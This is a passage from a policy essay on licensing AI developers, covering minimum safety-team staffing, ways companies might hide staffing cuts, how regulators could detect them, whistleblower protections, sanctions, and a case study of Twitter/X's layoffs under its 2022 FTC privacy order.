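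### When people resign

Requiring approval cannot keep a team together, because employees are free to leave, as Superalignment's leaders did. Through the licence, the regulator can only control what the company does after people leave.

If the company loses the head of a function or anyone the baseline lists as a single point of dependence, it should report the loss within two working days. A named deputy should take over immediately. Since a deputy may leave along with the leader, the company should name a second one from another team. It might then have 90 days to fill the head's post and 180 days to fill the others. Specialists are scarce, so a company that misses these deadlines despite a serious search should face tighter limits on its work, not the loss of its licence.

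Suppose testing one model takes eight people, so the minimum of 32 testers can handle four models at once. If nine of the 40 testers resign, the remaining 31 can fully test only three. The company must then postpone one of its four releases until it has a 32nd qualified tester. This gives it a strong reason to hire, and the public does not have to rely on rushed tests. A new employee should count towards the minimum only once they have the skills listed in the baseline, because otherwise the company could fill the empty posts with any available staff, regardless of skill.

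Limits on work could let a company delay a competitor's model by hiring away its testers. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting the affected developer borrow qualified testers from an approved outside organisation. The limits would also give testers more bargaining power. This may be good if it makes managers treat them well, but testers could also use it in an ordinary pay dispute.

A company that falls below a staffing minimum because of resignations should not be in breach if it reports the shortfall promptly and limits its work. Companies that expected a fine for every resignation would have good reason to hide them.

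### Losses that the organisation chart hides

A hiring freeze can shrink a safety team without anyone deciding to shrink it. If the team of 40 testers loses 15% of its members each year and the company replaces none of them, 34 remain after one year and 29 after two. The team falls below its minimum after about 16 months. The model clause would require notice earlier, once more than four posts had been empty for over 90 days. The simplest remedy is to exempt required safety posts from any general freeze.

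Compute is easier to withhold, because a team can keep its full quota and still wait for chips. Suppose testers have a quota of 100,000 chip-hours a month, but their jobs run only when researchers don't need the machines. If they get 60,000 hours and half come after the release decision, only 30,000 could have informed it. The company should report how much compute it delivered and how long safety jobs waited, since its scheduling software records both. Such records would have made OpenAI's pledge of compute to its Superalignment team much easier to check.

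Managers can also leave all 40 testers on the team's list and lend 12 of them full-time to product groups. That leaves 28 people doing the team's work, below its minimum, although nobody has formally transferred. Returns to the regulator should count the time people spend on a function, whatever team they belong to.

A company can hide a loss of safety work by changing labels. It can call product engineers "safety engineers" to raise its count of safety staff, or rename a required test a "quality check" and later drop it. The new label doesn't change the company's legal duty, but officials still have to notice the loss. The best way is to compare what the same people did before and after the relabelling.

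### How a regulator would find out

Quarterly staffing returns are the cheapest check. For each function, they should list the filled and vacant posts, the time people spent on it, the compute it received, and the person responsible for each required test and safeguard. A senior manager should certify the return and face personal penalties for knowingly signing a false one. Officials can compare the figures with payroll and computer records, which are harder to manipulate than an organisation chart.

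Returns cannot show whether testers feel able to report a bad result, so inspectors also need to talk to them. Inspectors should choose the interviewees themselves and speak to them without a manager present. Even a few interviews can reveal that testers are doing other work. If 12 of 40 testers actually work on products, an inspector who picks five at random has an 85% chance of meeting at least one of the 12, and one who picks ten has a chance of over 98%. The interviews will reveal this only if people answer honestly, which they may not do if they fear for their jobs.

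Current law protects AI workers unevenly. California's SB 53 protects only some safety staff, while New York's general whistleblower law also covers former employees and contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

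A licence condition would itself help expose unreported changes, because whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct or serious danger. Today, a tester who reports that a team has shrunk from 40 people to 24 may be describing neither. If the licence required at least 32, the same tester would be reporting a breach.

The statute should also protect staff who have moved to other work or left, and void any contract that stops them from talking to the regulator. In May 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise the company, after Vox reported that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Dismissals are harder to judge, as in the dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety staff. If an employee reported a concern in the previous year, the company should have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

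### Twitter's cuts under a federal order

In May 2022 Twitter settled charges that it had used phone numbers and email addresses that users provided for account security to target advertising. It paid $150 million and accepted a 20-year order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Five months later Elon Musk bought the company, since renamed X, and cut its staff by about half.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* contained many of the tools described above. Twitter had to run a privacy and security programme, put qualified employees in charge of it, and assess the risks of each new product before launch. An outside assessor approved by the FTC would check the programme, and a senior manager had to certify compliance every year. The company also had to answer the FTC's questions under oath within 14 days and let officials interview any employee who agreed.

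The order did not require approval for staff cuts. Twitter had to report changes in corporate structure that might affect compliance, such as a merger or sale, within 14 days after they happened. That wording does not clearly cover layoffs.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. The first layoffs came on 4 November 2022, eight days after the takeover. Within days the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned. They were the last members of the committee that adapted the company's data practices to the order. Nearly half of the team for security, governance, risk and compliance also left.

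The former security chief testified that about half of the security programme's controls no longer had an owner. The former privacy chief put the figure for privacy controls at about 37%. He also said that the company launched its paid verification service, Twitter Blue, without the normal security and privacy review. Twitter suspended the service a day later because people were using it to impersonate others. Musk also reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist full access to the company's systems. The few experienced security employees who remained stepped in and limited that access.

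The FTC wrote to Twitter on 10 November, six days after the first layoffs. Some staff had left "before the FTC could talk to them" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The agency questioned five former employees under oath. It also questioned a partner at Ernst & Young, the outside assessor, which had resigned in February 2023. He said that Twitter had lacked the staff to support the assessment and that his firm's main contact had changed six times in two months.

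This is strong evidence that the cuts damaged the programme, but it comes from one side's filing and relies on people who had left the company. It does not establish that the cuts caused users' data to leak. X asked a federal court to end the settlement and block Musk's questioning. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023), the judge refused because he had no power over the FTC's own order, so he did not decide whether the agency had overreached. An AI licensing statute could keep such challenges from going to the wrong court by naming the one that hears complaints about the regulator's demands.

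X told the court that the FTC had sent 17 letters with more than 200 demands since the takeover, compared with three letters in the five months before it. Republicans in the House of Representatives counted more than 350 demands in 12 letters and called this a campaign of harassment. The Washington Times (2023) reported that these demands covered the reasons for one lawyer's dismissal and any internal communication "relating to Elon Musk". X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) complains that the FTC also asked the company to identify every journalist it had given internal documents to, and puts the cost of the order at nearly $17 million.

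A company that loses half its staff and three senior compliance officers in two weeks should expect more questions. The request for journalists' names is harder to defend. The FTC had reason to ask what user data outsiders could reach, but it could have asked that without requesting names. The demand for every message about the owner also goes well beyond privacy.

The Ernst & Young partner gave critics another argument when he testified that the FTC seemed to want to influence the result before his firm had begun its assessment. Officials could reasonably expect the assessor to find gaps, because they already knew that many controls had no owner. But a finding loses much of its value as evidence if the regulator tells the assessor what to find. An AI regulator should put its instructions to assessors in writing, limit its demands to records about safety functions, and have a separate official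 approve any request that involves the press or political speech.

X now wants the FTC to end the order, arguing that the company that accepted it no longer exists and that everyone responsible for the original failures has left. The FTC (2026) invited public comments, and MLex's *Public comments on X petition over US FTC privacy order* (2026) reports that it received nearly 80. Thirteen states led by Iowa supported X and said the FTC had "weaponized" the order, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*. The privacy group EPIC and its allies want the FTC to keep the order. The FTC does not appear to have announced a decision.

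Accepting X's argument would be dangerous for a licensing regime, because a company could replace its safety staff and then cite their absence as a reason for lighter supervision. The 2022 order bound Twitter's "successors and assigns", and an AI licence should also bind those of the developer.

The FTC had to spend months investigating how the layoffs affected the programme. With minimum staffing levels and a prior-approval rule, the layoffs themselves could have been a breach on 4 November. The rule could not have prevented the three resignations, but with named deputies, more of the controls might still have had someone responsible for them.

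### Sanctions and rebuilding

Penalties should rise with the harm and with how far the company tried to hide it.

| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| A return was late, but no capability was lost | Warning and a short deadline |
| Resignations took a function below its minimum, and the company said so promptly | Recovery plan and limits on the affected work, without a fine |
| The company made a cut without the required notice | Fine, and an order to halt further changes |
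| The company made a change without the required approval | Larger fine, an order to restore the old arrangement, and no new releases until it does |
| Managers hid a loss or certified false figures | Personal penalties, and suspension or loss of the licence |

A fine deters only if its expected cost exceeds the company's expected gain. Suppose a developer saves $16 million a year by cutting 16 testers, and has a one in two chance of getting caught after a year. The fine must then exceed $32 million for the cut to lose money on average. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low.

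Suspending the licence is a more serious threat, but millions of people may be using the company's existing models, and somebody has to keep monitoring those models. A suspension should therefore stop new training and releases while requiring the company to keep its monitoring and safeguards running. If the only available penalty were a complete shutdown, officials would probably never use it.

A regulator can order a company to restore a safety team's posts, budget and access to models, but it cannot force the team's former members to return. Some will have joined competitors, and those still at the company may not want to leave their new jobs. Their replacements need time to learn which unusual results matter.

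X's experience suggests that rebuilding is possible. The company says in its petition that it built a new programme with new staff, and that its replacement assessor found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. If so, X had a working programme again about seven months after the first layoffs. But X made these claims while trying to end its supervision. Rebuilding may also be harder for an AI developer, because few people have tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities, while privacy and security have established standards and many experienced specialists.

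Detecting an unreported change quickly therefore matters more than the size of the fine. If officials learn within days that a company is breaking up its testing team, they can order it to stop further transfers, preserve the test records and maintain the remaining testers' access to models. If they find out a year later, they may have to limit the company's releases while it trains a new team.
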